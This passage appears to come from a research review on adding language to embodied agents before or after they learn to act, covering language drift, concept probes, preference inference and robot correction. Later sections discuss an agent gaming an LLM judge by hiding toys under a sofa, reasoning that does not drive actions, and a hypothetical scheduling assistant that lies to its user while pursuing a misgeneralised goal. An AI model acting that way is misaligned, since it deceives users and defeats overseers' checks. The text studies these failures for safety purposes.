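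| DECSTR (Akakzia and colleagues) | its own practice, with some help | nine statements chosen by designers | 5,000 descriptions from a program |
| Playhouse agent (Sumers and colleagues) | people following instructions | none, as it took English directly | about 10,000 labels from Flamingo |
| GenRL (Mazzaglia and colleagues) | exploration and practice for reward | its own world model | a pretrained model of video and text |

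DECSTR and GenRL are the most relevant to an agent that learns entirely from its own experience. DECSTR shows that language can be quick to add when the goal codes already match what the sentences describe, but its designers arranged that match in advance. GenRL provides a usable link between language and codes that nobody designed, but its instructions covered little more than simple movements and kitchen tasks.

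The XLand agents would probably be more like DECSTR. Their designers could have a program write a sentence for each predicate, such as "hold the purple sphere", and train a translator on combinations of these sentences. The agents might then follow many English instructions after very little extra training, but only instructions that their predicates can express.

An agent without designer-made codes would need something like GenRL's connector, which relies on the pretrained model recognising from video what the agent is doing. This should work for walking or opening a microwave, which appear in many human videos, but is less likely to work for a strategy that the agent invented and that no person has filmed or named.

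## Does it matter whether language comes first or last?

Language could be harder to add late than early for two reasons. The agent may already have habits that conflict with the words it is taught. It may also lack the concepts that the words refer to, because nothing in its training required them. Researchers have studied both problems, though mostly in settings much simpler than a house or a video game.

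### Human language before or after a private code

Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020) compared the two orders directly in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*. They trained pairs of agents, a speaker and a listener, in two ways. In supervised learning, the agents copied examples of a target language. In self-play, they earned reward for communicating successfully with each other, using any code that worked.

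In one game, the speaker received an object with six properties, such as shape and colour, each with ten possible values. It sent six words, and the listener had to reconstruct the object from them. The target language was artificial, with one word for each value. In the other game, the target language was English. The speaker described a photo, and the listener had to pick it out of ten photos.

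In both games, agents did best when they used all the examples of the target language before any self-play. With this order, they needed the fewest examples to reach 95% accuracy in the object game and were most accurate in the photo game when the number of examples was fixed at 10,000.

Lowe and colleagues give three explanations. Untrained agents have trouble establishing a code because the listener learns to ignore meaningless messages, and the speaker then gains nothing by sending better ones. If a code does emerge, it usually differs a lot from human language. Later training on examples from people corrects the code only in the cases those examples cover.

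The last problem is easiest to see with four words. Suppose people provide examples of the words A, B and C, but not D:

```
                          A         B          C          D
target language           circle    square     triangle   star

self-play first           square    triangle   star       circle
  then examples           circle    square     triangle   circle

examples first            circle    square     triangle   ?
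  then self-play          circle    square     triangle   star
```

The agent that started with self-play ends up with two words for "circle" and none for "star". The other agent fills the gap correctly, because only "star" lets it name every shape. In a ten-word version of the game, agents trained with self-play and then examples made the same kind of mistake.

A private code did not help much even when it had an ideal structure. The researchers generated 50 languages with the target language's structure but its words swapped around. An agent that first learned from these languages needed about three times as many examples of the target language as one that learned from agents trained in the better order.

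Needing three times as many examples is a considerable drawback, but the agent still learned the language. The result applies to agents that start with a rival language, whereas an agent that learned to tidy rooms on its own has no private word for "cup" that English must replace. If it has goal codes, a translator can leave them as they are. The games were also very simple, with one message and one answer each, and the researchers note that they did not study pretraining on text or instruction following.

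The photo game also complicates the advice to put language first. Agents that received all their examples first and then only self-play did much worse than agents that alternated between the two. Each round of self-play usually made the agents worse at English, but the next round of examples more than made up for the loss.

### How reward changes a language

Researchers call this loss "language drift." It happens when training rewards success at a task and nothing keeps the agent's words close to human usage.

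Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured it with two translation models. The first translated French into English, and the second translated that English into German. Both had learned from human translations. The researchers then rewarded the first model only for how well the German came out. They scored both translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's wording matches a human one:

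| Training | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Before the reward | 27.2 | 16.3 |
| First model kept fixed | 27.2 | 22.4 |
| Reward for the German | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Reward for the German, fluent English and a match with a picture | 26.2 | 27.9 |

When the models were rewarded only for their German, the English score fell by more than half. The second model could still use the damaged English because it was learning at the same time. But most of the improvement in German did not require this decline in the English, since the German score rose to 22.4 even when the first model could not change. The best German came from the models that also had to produce fluent English matching a picture of the scene.

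Drift can also change the meaning of sentences that still look normal. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) trained a speaker to describe one of two cartoon scenes so that a listener could pick it out. A speaker that learned from reward alone succeeded 98% of the time with the listener it had trained with, but only 50% of the time with people, the same as guessing. A speaker that learned from human captions succeeded with people 78% of the time. After further training on reward, this fell to 62%, or 69% when the researchers penalised the speaker for moving away from its original English.

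Sometimes the grammar broke down, as in "it is camping camping". Sometimes a word changed its meaning, so that "tree" referred to the ground. In the subtlest cases, the speaker and listener gave ordinary sentences private meanings. For example, a speaker that could only choose among captions written by people once chose "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both scenes. The listener still picked the right scene, but a person could only guess. As the researchers let more of the two networks change during training, the agents' success with each other rose from 88% to 96%, while their success with people fell from 92% to 88%.

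The best remedy for language drift was to leave the language model unchanged and have a separate component learn from reward which of the model's 20 proposed captions to use. This speaker succeeded with people 86% of the time. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) instead reduced drift by periodically training a fresh copy of the agent to imitate the one that had learned from reward.

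Similar drift occurs in language models that write out their reasoning and are rewarded only for the final answer. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) describes a model trained this way that confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog. To measure how readable such reasoning was, the researchers gave parts of it to other models, without the original maths question, and had them guess the answer.

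For two of the three models they trained, the reasoning was harder to follow after training on reward than after imitation of written solutions. The exception was Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after answering. Drift therefore seems most likely when reward teaches a model something new. Separate training runs of the other two models also drifted in different directions, so their reasoning was harder for one another to follow. (The models were small, and all the tests used one set of school maths problems.)

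Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. But their definition of drift includes the model becoming more certain of the right answer, so the proof doesn't show that keeping reasoning readable must lower the reward much. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the constraints on English even improved the translations.

An agent that knows language before it learns to act may therefore stop using words as people do. The SIMA 2 team already had to mix ordinary text and images into the action training to preserve Gemini's abilities. Those abilities might need more protection during a longer period of learning from reward alone.

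### Learning English from text and actions from reward

Language and action can also come from separate training. In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (Hill, Mokrá and colleagues, 2020), an agent learned from reward to move objects around a simulated room. Its instructions, such as "Put a mug on the tray", followed a template and used only 19 different words. The agent turned them into numbers using BERT, a model already trained on a large amount of text. BERT stayed unchanged while the rest of the agent trained.

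The researchers then tested the agent on instructions typed by people, which contained 180 different words and many mistakes, such as "Keep the cup in atub". Some versions of the agent also had random typing errors in their training instructions, with each letter having a 1% chance of being replaced by a neighbour on the keyboard. Guessing would give 17%:

| Language encoder | Template instructions | Both nouns replaced by synonyms | Instructions from people |
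|---|---|---|---|
| Not pretrained | 98% | 10% | 42% |
| Not pretrained, with typing errors | 97% | 13% | 56% |
| BERT | 99% | 47% | 43% |
| BERT, with typing errors | 98% | 70% | 70% |

In a small comparison, human players succeeded at 69% of the tasks, since some instructions were unclear or named the wrong object. BERT helped the agent a lot with synonyms. With real instructions, the version in the table hardly helped until the agent had practised with typing errors, but two other ways of connecting BERT to the agent reached 49% and 54% without that practice. BERT's advantage was small in an easier task, where the agent had to find one of two objects. The agent reached 73% with BERT and typing-error practice, compared with 69% with the same kind of untrained encoder as in the table.

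This shows that an agent doesn't have to learn most of its English by acting. It learned 19 words in the room and could respond to many others because BERT represents words with similar meanings, such as "mug" and "cup", in similar ways. But the agent received its instructions through BERT from the start of its training, rather than only after it had learned to act.

The method also relies on each new word being close to something the agent has learned to do. The agent can respond to "cup" with the behaviour it learned for "mug", but it has no behaviour to use for "fragile" if it has never treated any object as fragile. Whether language can be added late therefore depends partly on which concepts an agent develops without language.

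### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a useful test case because it learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became much stronger than any person. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked inside its network for human chess concepts, ranging from whether a player could capture the opponent's queen to how safe the king was.

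They used probes, which are simple formulas that try to work out a concept from the network's internal activity:

```
estimate of the concept = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂ + ... + b
```

Each a is one of the 16,384 numbers that a layer of the network produces for a chess position. The researchers fitted the weights w on up to 100,000 positions from human games, forced most of the weights towards zero, and tested the formula on other positions. They kept the formula simple so that the probe could not work out the concept by itself. They also fitted probes to the raw board position. If a probe did better on the network's activity than on the raw board, the network had probably computed something relevant to the concept.

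Many concepts were easy to recover, including threats of checkmate. A probe also predicted over 75% of the variation in the overall score that Stockfish, a conventional chess program, gave to positions. Many of these concepts became recoverable about 32,000 steps into a million-step training run, and a second run gave similar results. Other concepts, many of them about pawns, were hard or impossible to recover, though the researchers suspect this was partly a weakness of their probes.

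AlphaZero therefore developed concepts that people would recognise, without learning from people. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) also found features in AlphaZero's games that do not appear in human games. The researchers extracted concepts from its network that people lacked, and had four of the world's top grandmasters study them.

The grandmasters learned from example positions because the concepts had no names. Users of an embodied agent might similarly learn some of its concepts while it learns some of their words. But the teachers and pupils in the AlphaZero work all knew chess extremely well, whereas someone who wants a room tidied is unlikely to spend hours studying an agent's concepts first.

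### A concept the agent has but does not use

An agent may not act on a concept even when that concept can be recovered from its network. Suppose an agent in a simulated house has learned to recognise shiny surfaces because reflections make navigation harder. Glass is shiny, so a probe might identify glass cups quite reliably. Someone could then teach the agent the word "glass", and it would fetch the glass cup when asked. But if it has always handled glass and plastic the same way, telling it to "be careful with the glass" might not change how it handles the cup.

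McGrath and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that their probes show correlation and not causation, and may have found something that merely tends to accompany the human concept. The natural test is to change the relevant activity in the network and see whether the agent chooses a different move. However, an artificial change may put the network into a state that never occurs in normal play, so a strange move would be hard to interpret.

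*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) used probes and tests of behaviour to study a version of AlphaZero that played Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. In a pattern called a bridge, two of a player's pieces have two empty cells between them, and either cell would connect them, so if the opponent takes one, the player can take the other. The researchers set up positions where the agent would win only if it replied correctly. By the end of training, it could use the bridge and the other helpful patterns they tested.

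This is better evidence than a probe alone, because the agent had to use the pattern. But Lovering and colleagues did not show that the activity found by their probes caused the winning moves. All the positions also involved stopping an opponent who was about to win, so a more general habit of blocking might explain part of the success.

### Do separately trained models converge?

If all capable networks developed similar concepts, an agent trained without language would probably have many that match human words. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed something close to this premise, called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), it holds that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when they are trained on different kinds of data, such as images and text.

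Researchers can't directly compare the numbers inside two networks, so they compare how each network arranges the same items. For instance, an image model might place a photo of a mug closest to photos of a cup, a teapot and a bowl. A text model might place the mug's caption closest to captions for a cup, a teapot and a saucer. Two of the three neighbours match. Other measures compare the similarities between all the items at once.

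*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. The main criticism is that larger models can get higher similarity scores by chance. To measure this, researchers shuffle the items, so that the mug in one model is paired with, say, a bicycle in the other, and calculate the score again. Suppose the original score rises from 0.30 for small models to 0.40 for large ones, but the shuffled score also rises from 0.15 to 0.25. Chance would then explain the whole increase, so the increase would not be evidence of convergence.

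*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that when critics made this correction, the trend largely disappeared from measures that compare the whole arrangement. It remained in measures that compare only the closest neighbours, although models that agreed on the neighbours did not agree on the distances to them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute the correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that the trend can disappear because of how the critics corrected scores that pick the best match among many layers, and they consider it an open question whether whole arrangements converge.

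Similarity can also come from the design of the networks. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained language models scored 0.864 on one measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612. The trained models were most alike in how they processed their input, but this similarity did not extend to how they turned the input into a decision. In an agent, that later step determines its actions, such as how it handles a fragile cup.

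Agreement about neighbours would still be useful for adding language. If an agent represented mugs as similar to cups and different from chairs, teaching it the word "mug" would have a good chance of producing sensible behaviour for "cup" too. But two systems can agree on neighbours for different reasons. A language model may associate mugs with bowls because people eat and drink from them, while the agent groups them because both fit in its gripper. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more general objection that similarity between models does not establish what their representations are about.

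### From chess to an invented world

AlphaZero and human players had the same board, rules and aim. AlphaZero's input listed the position of each type of piece, so it did not have to discover that pawns and queens exist. Many human chess concepts exist because they help people win, and they would help any other player win too. It is much less clear that an agent playing in an invented world would form the human concepts of a guest, a mess or somebody else's property.

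Results from image models also may not apply to agents trained in simulation, because people chose what to photograph, and the photos show the world that human language describes. An agent trained in XLand may well have a concept of support, because it has to stand on things, but it has no reason to develop a concept of breakage, because nothing there breaks.

Even if an agent and a language model match on the items used to compare them, they might not match on others. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out that two networks can arrange one set of inputs similarly and other inputs differently, so a match on coloured blocks would be weak evidence of a match on kitchens. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) also describes the question of whether convergence applies to models that predict the results of actions as largely unexplored.

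### Decisive or merely expensive?

One argument that order is decisive is that an agent trained on reward may learn to ignore distinctions that don't help it earn more. If china and plastic cups always brought the same reward, the agent may barely distinguish them, and its habits of grasping and stacking will have formed without that distinction. Before it ever controls a hand, a language model has learned from text that china breaks, so its actions can depend on this from the beginning. A version of the block-stacking agent DECSTR that used coordinates could build all the same arrangements as the original, but sentences were very hard to connect to its goals. Language added late might have the same trouble with much of what people care about.

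One argument is that order affects only how much training an agent needs, because networks can keep learning. If an agent ignores the difference between china and plastic, its designers can make china cups breakable and train it further. In Lowe and colleagues' object game, starting with the wrong languages tripled the number of examples needed, but the agent still reached 95%. AlphaZero shows that reward alone can produce many concepts that people have names for, and a pretrained encoder such as BERT can supply much of the vocabulary. Learning language first also requires continued training, because the agent's use of words can drift if it isn't corrected.

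For words like "red", "on" or "behind", the evidence suggests that the order mainly affects how much training the agent needs. An agent usually has to make these distinctions to act well, so it can learn to match the words to them. For words like "fragile" or "borrowed", the effect of order is much less clear. Designers could train the agent further to add the missing concept, but they would also have to change habits that formed without it. The chess and communication experiments don't show how thoroughly later training would change those habits.

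### An experiment on order

To separate the two cases, researchers could train three agents with the same network in the same simulated house. All three would get the same practice and the same language examples, but one would get the language first, one throughout and one last. The researchers would then repeat the experiment with more and more language examples. These invented figures show why one comparison would not be enough:

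| Language examples | Language throughout | Language last, if order is a cost | Language last, if order is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 100,000 | 80% | 60% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 88% | 47% |

With 10,000 examples, the two possibilities look the same. With a million, the late learner has either nearly caught up or stopped improving.

The test should include words for things that affected reward during practice, such as "red", and words for things that didn't, such as "fragile" in a house where the agent could break vases without losing reward. The researchers would then give the agent two instructions. "Bring me something fragile" only requires it to recognise a vase, while "clear the table, and be careful with anything fragile" requires it to handle the vase differently. If the late learner could follow the first instruction but not the second, it would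 have learned the word without changing its habits.

They should also run two versions of the late learner, one with a frozen policy and one whose policy can keep learning. If only the second version handled the vases carefully, the policy would have lacked the concept at first but been able to learn it. Each version would need several training runs, since Lowe and colleagues found that agents trained the same way could perform quite differently.

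Finally, all the agents should practise for reward again, without language, and then repeat the tests. If the agent that learned language first no longer took care with the vases, its advantage would have been temporary.

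## Which benefits for specifying goals would language added late bring?

Suppose an agent has learned to carry, stack and open things in thousands of simulated houses. Its designers then teach it English, and its owner types "tidy the room before the guests arrive". English would probably bring the agent some of the five benefits much more easily than others.

A wide vocabulary is the easiest benefit to add. A pretrained encoder helped an agent that had learned 19 words respond to many others, so such an encoder could also connect "settee" with what the agent does when told about a sofa. Words like "room" and "toy" should cause little trouble, but "guests" might if nobody ever visited the simulated houses.

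Whether the agent can follow a new combination of words depends on the role those words play. It could probably follow "Put the green cushion on the armchair" even if it had never moved a green cushion. "But leave the jigsaw out" is riskier because it implies a negation, and agents did poorly in tests of "not". "Before the guests arrive" also requires a goal space that can represent a deadline.

### Why descriptions leave out what people take for granted

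Unstated defaults are harder to add. Most methods for adding language late use descriptions of behaviour, and people describe only what seems worth mentioning. If the agent puts the toys in their box, the description probably won't mention that it left the post on the table and the lamp standing. Someone who asks for a tidy room leaves out the same things, so the agent can learn to match descriptions with requests without learning anything about post or lamps.

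Hindsight relabelling can even teach an agent the wrong default. Suppose the agent breaks a vase on a fifth of its trips to the toy box. "Put the toys in the box" is a true description of every trip, so every trip becomes an example of how to follow that instruction. An agent that copies these examples accurately will still break a vase on a fifth of its trips.

Recordings of people contain more information, because people walk around a vase even when nobody mentions it. But as with the Playhouse agent MIA, an agent can learn only the defaults that come up in the recordings.

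### Reading preferences from the room

The state of a room is also evidence of what its owner wants. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes a robot that Alice sends to a purple door, forgetting to mention a vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room without breaking the vase. If she didn't care about it, she might well have broken it by now, so the robot can infer that she does care.

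Their algorithm considers everything Alice could have done before the robot arrived, and looks for the preferences that make the present room most likely:

```
P(room | preferences)
   = Σ over possible pasts   P(past that ends in this room | preferences)
```

Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Alice has crossed the room by one of ten equally short routes, six of which go through the vase:

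```
chance that the vase is still intact
   if she doesn't care about it          0.4
   if she does                           1.0

belief that she cares, starting at 50%
   after one crossing      1 / (1 + 0.4)     ≈ 71%
   after three crossings   1 / (1 + 0.4³)    ≈ 94%
```

The robot adds the inferred preferences to the reward for its task. Shah and colleagues compared this with three other methods in small grid worlds:

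| Test | Follow the stated reward | Penalise any change | Penalise closing off options | Infer preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Moving toy train in the way | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples to pick, with no stated task | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Train that needs a battery nobody mentioned | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
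| Vase that Alice would never have passed | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

When the robot was penalised for any change, it immediately broke the toy train, because a broken train stays in the same place. Inferring preferences avoided this and allowed useful changes, such as putting a battery in the train.

The inference fails when the vase would be intact whether or not Alice cared about it. In the last test, none of her likely routes passed the vase, so the robot learned almost nothing from seeing it intact and walked through it. When the researchers no longer told the robot where Alice had started, it avoided the vase, because it then considered routes on which she could have broken it.

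This method requires no language and might suit an agent that learned by acting, since such an agent may have learned what each action would lead to, which the method requires. Shah and colleagues suggest comparing the room an agent finds with the states it reached while exploring. They also gave their algorithm a hand-written list of features, including the number of broken vases. An agent that doesn't distinguish broken vases from intact ones could not draw the inference.

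Tidying creates another difficulty. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019), a blog post about the same research, describes chores as ways in which people want their house to differ from how it is now. The intact vase shows what the owner wants, but the toys on the floor don't, although people left both where they are. An agent that gives too much weight to the present state of the room will leave the toys on the floor, while one that gives it too little may break the vase. The 2019 paper suggests that a robot could ask Alice about such conflicts, which requires some form of dialogue.

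### Using what the speaker is doing

People also make their requests clearer by what they do. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who puts three plates on a table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The speaker doesn't say how many, but three of each is a sensible guess.

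Their assistant starts with a list of possible goals and works out how the person and the assistant would achieve each one together. It then compares these plans with what the person did and said:

```
P(goal | actions, words)
   ∝  P(goal) × P(actions | plan for the goal) × P(words | plan for the goal)
```

A language model estimates only the last factor, the probability that someone with that plan would say those words. The other factors come from a planning program. An agent that learned to act without language might be able to supply the plans itself, which would let its designers add a language model without retraining its policy.

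The team tested the assistant in two simulated settings. One was a puzzle in which a person needs keys to reach one of four gems, and the other was a household with 6 to 12 possible tasks. The table shows the average probability that each version gave to the person's true goal:

| Evidence | Puzzle | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and words | 74% | 63% |
| Words only | 55% | 37% |
| Actions only | 31% | 25% |

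Human raters averaged 67% in the puzzle. No method could reach 100%, since some situations fitted more than one goal. GPT-4V, a 2023 language model that could also process images, averaged 29%, but newer models might do much better.

The assistant could also correct an incomplete request. When someone asked for one red key but needed two to reach the gem, it fetched both. When someone asked it to open a red door and there were two, it chose the one that led to both likely gems.

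The calculation of what the person wants has to leave out the assistant's own actions. If the assistant stood still and treated its inaction as part of the person's plan, it would conclude that the person probably wanted something that needed no help.

This approach could be quite useful in the living room. If the owner is laying the table for six when she asks for a tidy room, the agent could infer that the chairs should stay around the table. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list every possible goal in advance, which isn't practical for everything a person might mean by "tidy". Their assistant also can't ask a question when the evidence is ambiguous.

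Both methods can recover an assumption only if it is among the possibilities they include. A language model's training text covers many more of these assumptions than a designer could list, so an agent that gets language late would probably lose the most on defaults.

### Correcting an agent while it works

Correcting an agent as it acts looks more promising. In *Interactive Language*, Lynch, Wahid and colleagues (2022) trained a robot arm to push eight plastic blocks around a board. It chose a new movement five times a second, and a person could change the instruction at any moment. The researchers estimate that it could follow about 93.5% of 87,000 short instructions, based on ten attempts at each of 20 randomly chosen ones.

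They then asked people to guide the robot through longer tasks, such as arranging the blocks into a smiley face:

| How the person gave instructions | Average number | Success |
|---|---|---|
| All decided in advance | 6.5 | 25% |
| While watching the robot | 15 | 85% |

The robot's policy was the same in both cases. If a block slides in an unexpected direction, a person watching can say "nudge the triangle left a bit". Part of the difference may come from the number of instructions, which more than doubled, but much of the point of correction is that a person can add instructions. One person could also guide four robots at once, because the robots didn't need constant attention.

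The robot learned from recordings that people labelled afterwards, so its training resembled some methods for adding language late. Labelling was the slowest part. By the time training began, sixty-four people had labelled only 18% of the recordings from four robots.

A person will eventually tire of saying "left a bit". Shi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Yell At Your Robot*, built a robot that also learns from such remarks. It has two arms and two policies. The high-level policy looks at the scene and chooses an instruction, such as "pick up the sponge", and the low-level policy carries it out. When a person speaks, their words temporarily replace the high-level policy's instruction:

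```
instruction  =  the person's words,               if the person intervenes
                the high-level policy's choice,   otherwise
```

The system saves each correction with the camera images from around that moment. The researchers later retrain the high-level policy on this data and leave the low-level policy unchanged.

The robot had to pack three objects into a plastic bag, prepare a bag of trail mix and clean sweets off a plate. Before any corrections, it packed one object in 65% of trials, two in 20% and never all three. Spoken corrections raised its success at the stages of the three tasks by 15 to 50 percentage points. After retraining, it no longer needed anyone to speak to do 15 to 45 points better than it had at first. Its high-level policy now produced corrections such as "open the gripper wider" on its own.

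This is encouraging for adding language late, because the skills stayed the same and only the part that chose between them changed. An XLand agent with a translator could probably follow a correction like "not the cupboard, the box under the stairs" in the same way, since XLand agents already handled a change of goal code.

But the low-level policy in *Yell At Your Robot* had learned from language from the start, including how to respond to corrections. The recordings for the bag task alone contained 1,200 different instructions. When the researchers wanted to be able to give a new correction, they added recordings of people demonstrating it to the training data. Even when a person chose the instructions, the robot was far from perfect, which the researchers attribute to its low-level skills. Repeating an instruction won't help an agent that lacks the skill to follow it, such as setting a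 cup down gently.

To learn from a correction, an agent also has to know when it applies. "Not the cupboard" might mean that toys never go in there, or only that the cupboard is full today. The robot learned to repeat a correction in situations that looked similar. This works well when a sponge is slipping, but the robot could easily learn the wrong lesson about the cupboard, because the reason for the correction may not be visible.

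Besides accepting corrections, an agent in a dialogue can give progress updates and ask for help when something is unclear. *Spoken Language Interaction with Robots* (2020), a report from a research workshop, recommends that robots do both. A translator that only turns sentences into goal codes can't produce these messages. To ask a useful question, the agent would need a measure of how uncertain it is about what the owner means, and another component to put that uncertainty into words.

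### When written reasons don't drive the action

An agent could learn to write readable reasoning from recordings to which a language model has added plausible thoughts, as SIMA 2 did. The difficulty is that the agent can learn to reproduce both the thoughts and the actions without using one to produce the other:

```
the reasoning drives the action:      image → reasoning → action

the reasoning only accompanies it:    image → reasoning
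                                      image → action
```

Suppose a player in a recording walks to a tree, and the added text is "There is a tree on the left". Both arrangements can predict the text and the movement equally well, so a good score on the recordings doesn't show which one the agent learned. One way to find out is to replace the text while the agent is running. If the new text mentions a hut on the right and the agent still walks to the tree, the text had little influence on that decision.

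SIMA 2 also decides at each step whether to write reasoning, send a message or act, so some of its actions may have no written reason.

The problem is worse if the policy learned to act before it had any language and stays unchanged when language is added. Its decisions can't depend on the added text, so a model that explains them is in much the same position as a person watching a video of the agent. The model may guess correctly that the agent moved the newspapers because they were on the floor, but it could also give a more sensible reason than the policy's real one, which would wrongly reassure the owner.

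Giving the explaining model access to the agent's network might help, but different parts of one network can represent different goals. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found this in an agent that plays CoinRun, a game in which the goal is to reach a coin. One part of the agent's network chose actions and another estimated future reward, and the two parts had learned different goals in place of reaching the coin. A model that accurately described the part that estimated reward could therefore be wrong about where the agent would go.

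The robot in *Yell At Your Robot* is readable in a more limited way. Its high-level policy gives the low-level policy an instruction in words, so a person can read what is meant to control the next movement and object to it. The instruction doesn't show why the high-level policy chose it, and the low-level policy might ignore the words and follow the image, as some other robot models do. Still, an owner who could read "put the newspapers in the fireplace" a few seconds before the agent acted would have time to stop it.

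*Alignment of Language Agents* warns that agents need an incentive to give true and useful explanations. One possible incentive is to reward explanations that predict what the agent does when its situation changes. If the agent claims it moved the newspapers because they were on the floor, researchers could put them on the table and run it again to see whether it still moves them. Sullivan and Koller found that rewarding only the final result can make reasoning harder to follow.

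### A separate language model as interpreter or judge

Designers could also leave most of the understanding to a separate language model, which would turn "tidy the room before the guests arrive" into smaller goals, such as putting the toys in the box and leaving the post on the table. The model could ask the owner about the jigsaw and explain which goals it had chosen. The agent would get many of the benefits of language without learning language itself.

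The interpreter can only give the agent goals that the agent has codes for, though. If there is no code for handling a vase carefully, the interpreter could still send the agent around the other side of the table, provided the agent accepts goals that specify a route.

The model that instructs the agent also needs information about what the agent can do and what is happening. When Shi and colleagues used GPT-4V as their robot's high-level policy, it produced plausible reasoning but also commands to lower a gripper that was already touching the table and to release a sponge that was still mostly outside the bag. A newer model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but it would still have to learn which of this robot's skills were reliable.

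A language model used as a judge would watch the agent and assign it rewards, much as Gemini did for SIMA 2. These rewards could change the agent's habits as well as its instructions. For example, a judge that can recognise a broken vase can penalise the agent for breaking one, even if none of the original goal codes covered vases.

But reinforcement learning favours whatever the judge scores highly, including its mistakes. Suppose the judge can't tell when toys are under the sofa, and is right about everything else. Hiding the toys takes ten seconds and putting them away takes two minutes, so an agent that earns more for finishing quickly will tend to hide them more often:

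| | Toys hidden under the sofa | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| Before training with the judge | 1% of attempts | 99% |
| After training with the judge | 90% of attempts | 10% |

In this invented example, the judge would have tested as 99% accurate on the agent's early attempts. The judge didn't change, but the agent's training then made the judge's rare mistake common.

To catch this, people need to keep checking the judge on the agent's latest behaviour, as DeepMind's raters did when its Playhouse agents learned to build towers. Designers could also give the judge more camera angles or use a second model to check for problems the first missed. These changes would make hiding toys harder, but they wouldn't help with a default that no judge checks for.

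### Is understanding a goal enough?

Jan Leike's remark that language models were good news for alignment points to an optimistic argument, which has three premises:

1. A language model can work out most of what people want from a request, including much of what they leave unsaid.
2. Designers can therefore give a system its goal in ordinary language instead of writing a formula.
3. The system will then pursue that goal as people meant it.

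Much evidence supports the first premise, although language models still sometimes fill gaps with bad assumptions. The second seems reasonable if the first is true. Critics mainly dispute the third. They argue that any highly capable system would eventually learn what people want, because it would need to know this to predict them, and that the hard part was always making the system care. On this view, a model's ability to explain human wishes is weak evidence that it will act on them.

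*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the objection with an imaginary AI system that arranges Alice's social life. Before the pandemic, she always met her friends in restaurants, so the system could have learned to book restaurants rather than to do what she prefers. When the pandemic comes, it knows that she wants a video call but still tries to book a table. Its understanding of Alice makes it more persuasive, and it even tells her, falsely, that vaccinated people can't catch COVID.

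The general problem is goal misgeneralisation, where a capable system pursues the wrong goal even though its reward was correct. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it in CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, but usually ignored it.

Shah and colleagues found a similar failure in a simulated 3D world. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could often follow another player that knew the order. When the researchers replaced this player with one that always chose a wrong order, the agent still followed it and did much worse than if it had moved at random. Its input included its past rewards, so it had information showing that something was wrong. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck,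 which was a failure of ability.

These experiments show that a correct reward doesn't guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal. Neither agent had language, and we don't know whether either had any concept of what its designers wanted, so the experiments don't show an agent understanding one goal and pursuing another. The scheduling system would be an example of that, but it is hypothetical. Many of the experiments were also designed to produce the failure, so they are weak evidence of how common it is. Critics are therefore right that understanding a goal isn't enough to make an agent pursue it, but this evidence doesn't show how often a system that learned language first would understand the intended goal and still pursue a different one.

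Stating a goal in words doesn't guarantee the right behaviour either. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, an older language model, examples of sums with two unknown numbers, in which it had to ask for each number before answering. They instructed it to give the answer once it knew all the values. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked, "What's 6?" A current model would probably answer 8, but the example shows how a pattern in the training or prompt can override a written instruction, and how an agent could learn to ask questions without learning when they are useful.

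Optimists can point out that some of these failures were easy to fix. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun by moving the coin in 2% of the training levels. Once designers know which two goals their agent might confuse, they can often create situations where those goals require different actions, and a language model could help by listing things people normally take for granted. In one of the team's mazes, though, the agent kept going to the cheese's usual location instead of to the cheese until the researchers had varied that location over quite a large area.

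*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why rare situations may have too little influence. Imagine that the coin is somewhere else in 1% of training levels, and that an agent always runs to the end:

```
average reward:              99% of the maximum
regret where the coin moved: 100% − 0% = 100%
```

Regret is the difference between the best possible reward and the reward the agent earned. Training that maximises average reward does little to correct a 1% loss, whereas training that minimises the worst regret concentrates on the levels where the coin moved. In grid worlds, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary random variation, though they didn't always find the best policy. They also can't help if the coin never moves in any level the training software can generate.

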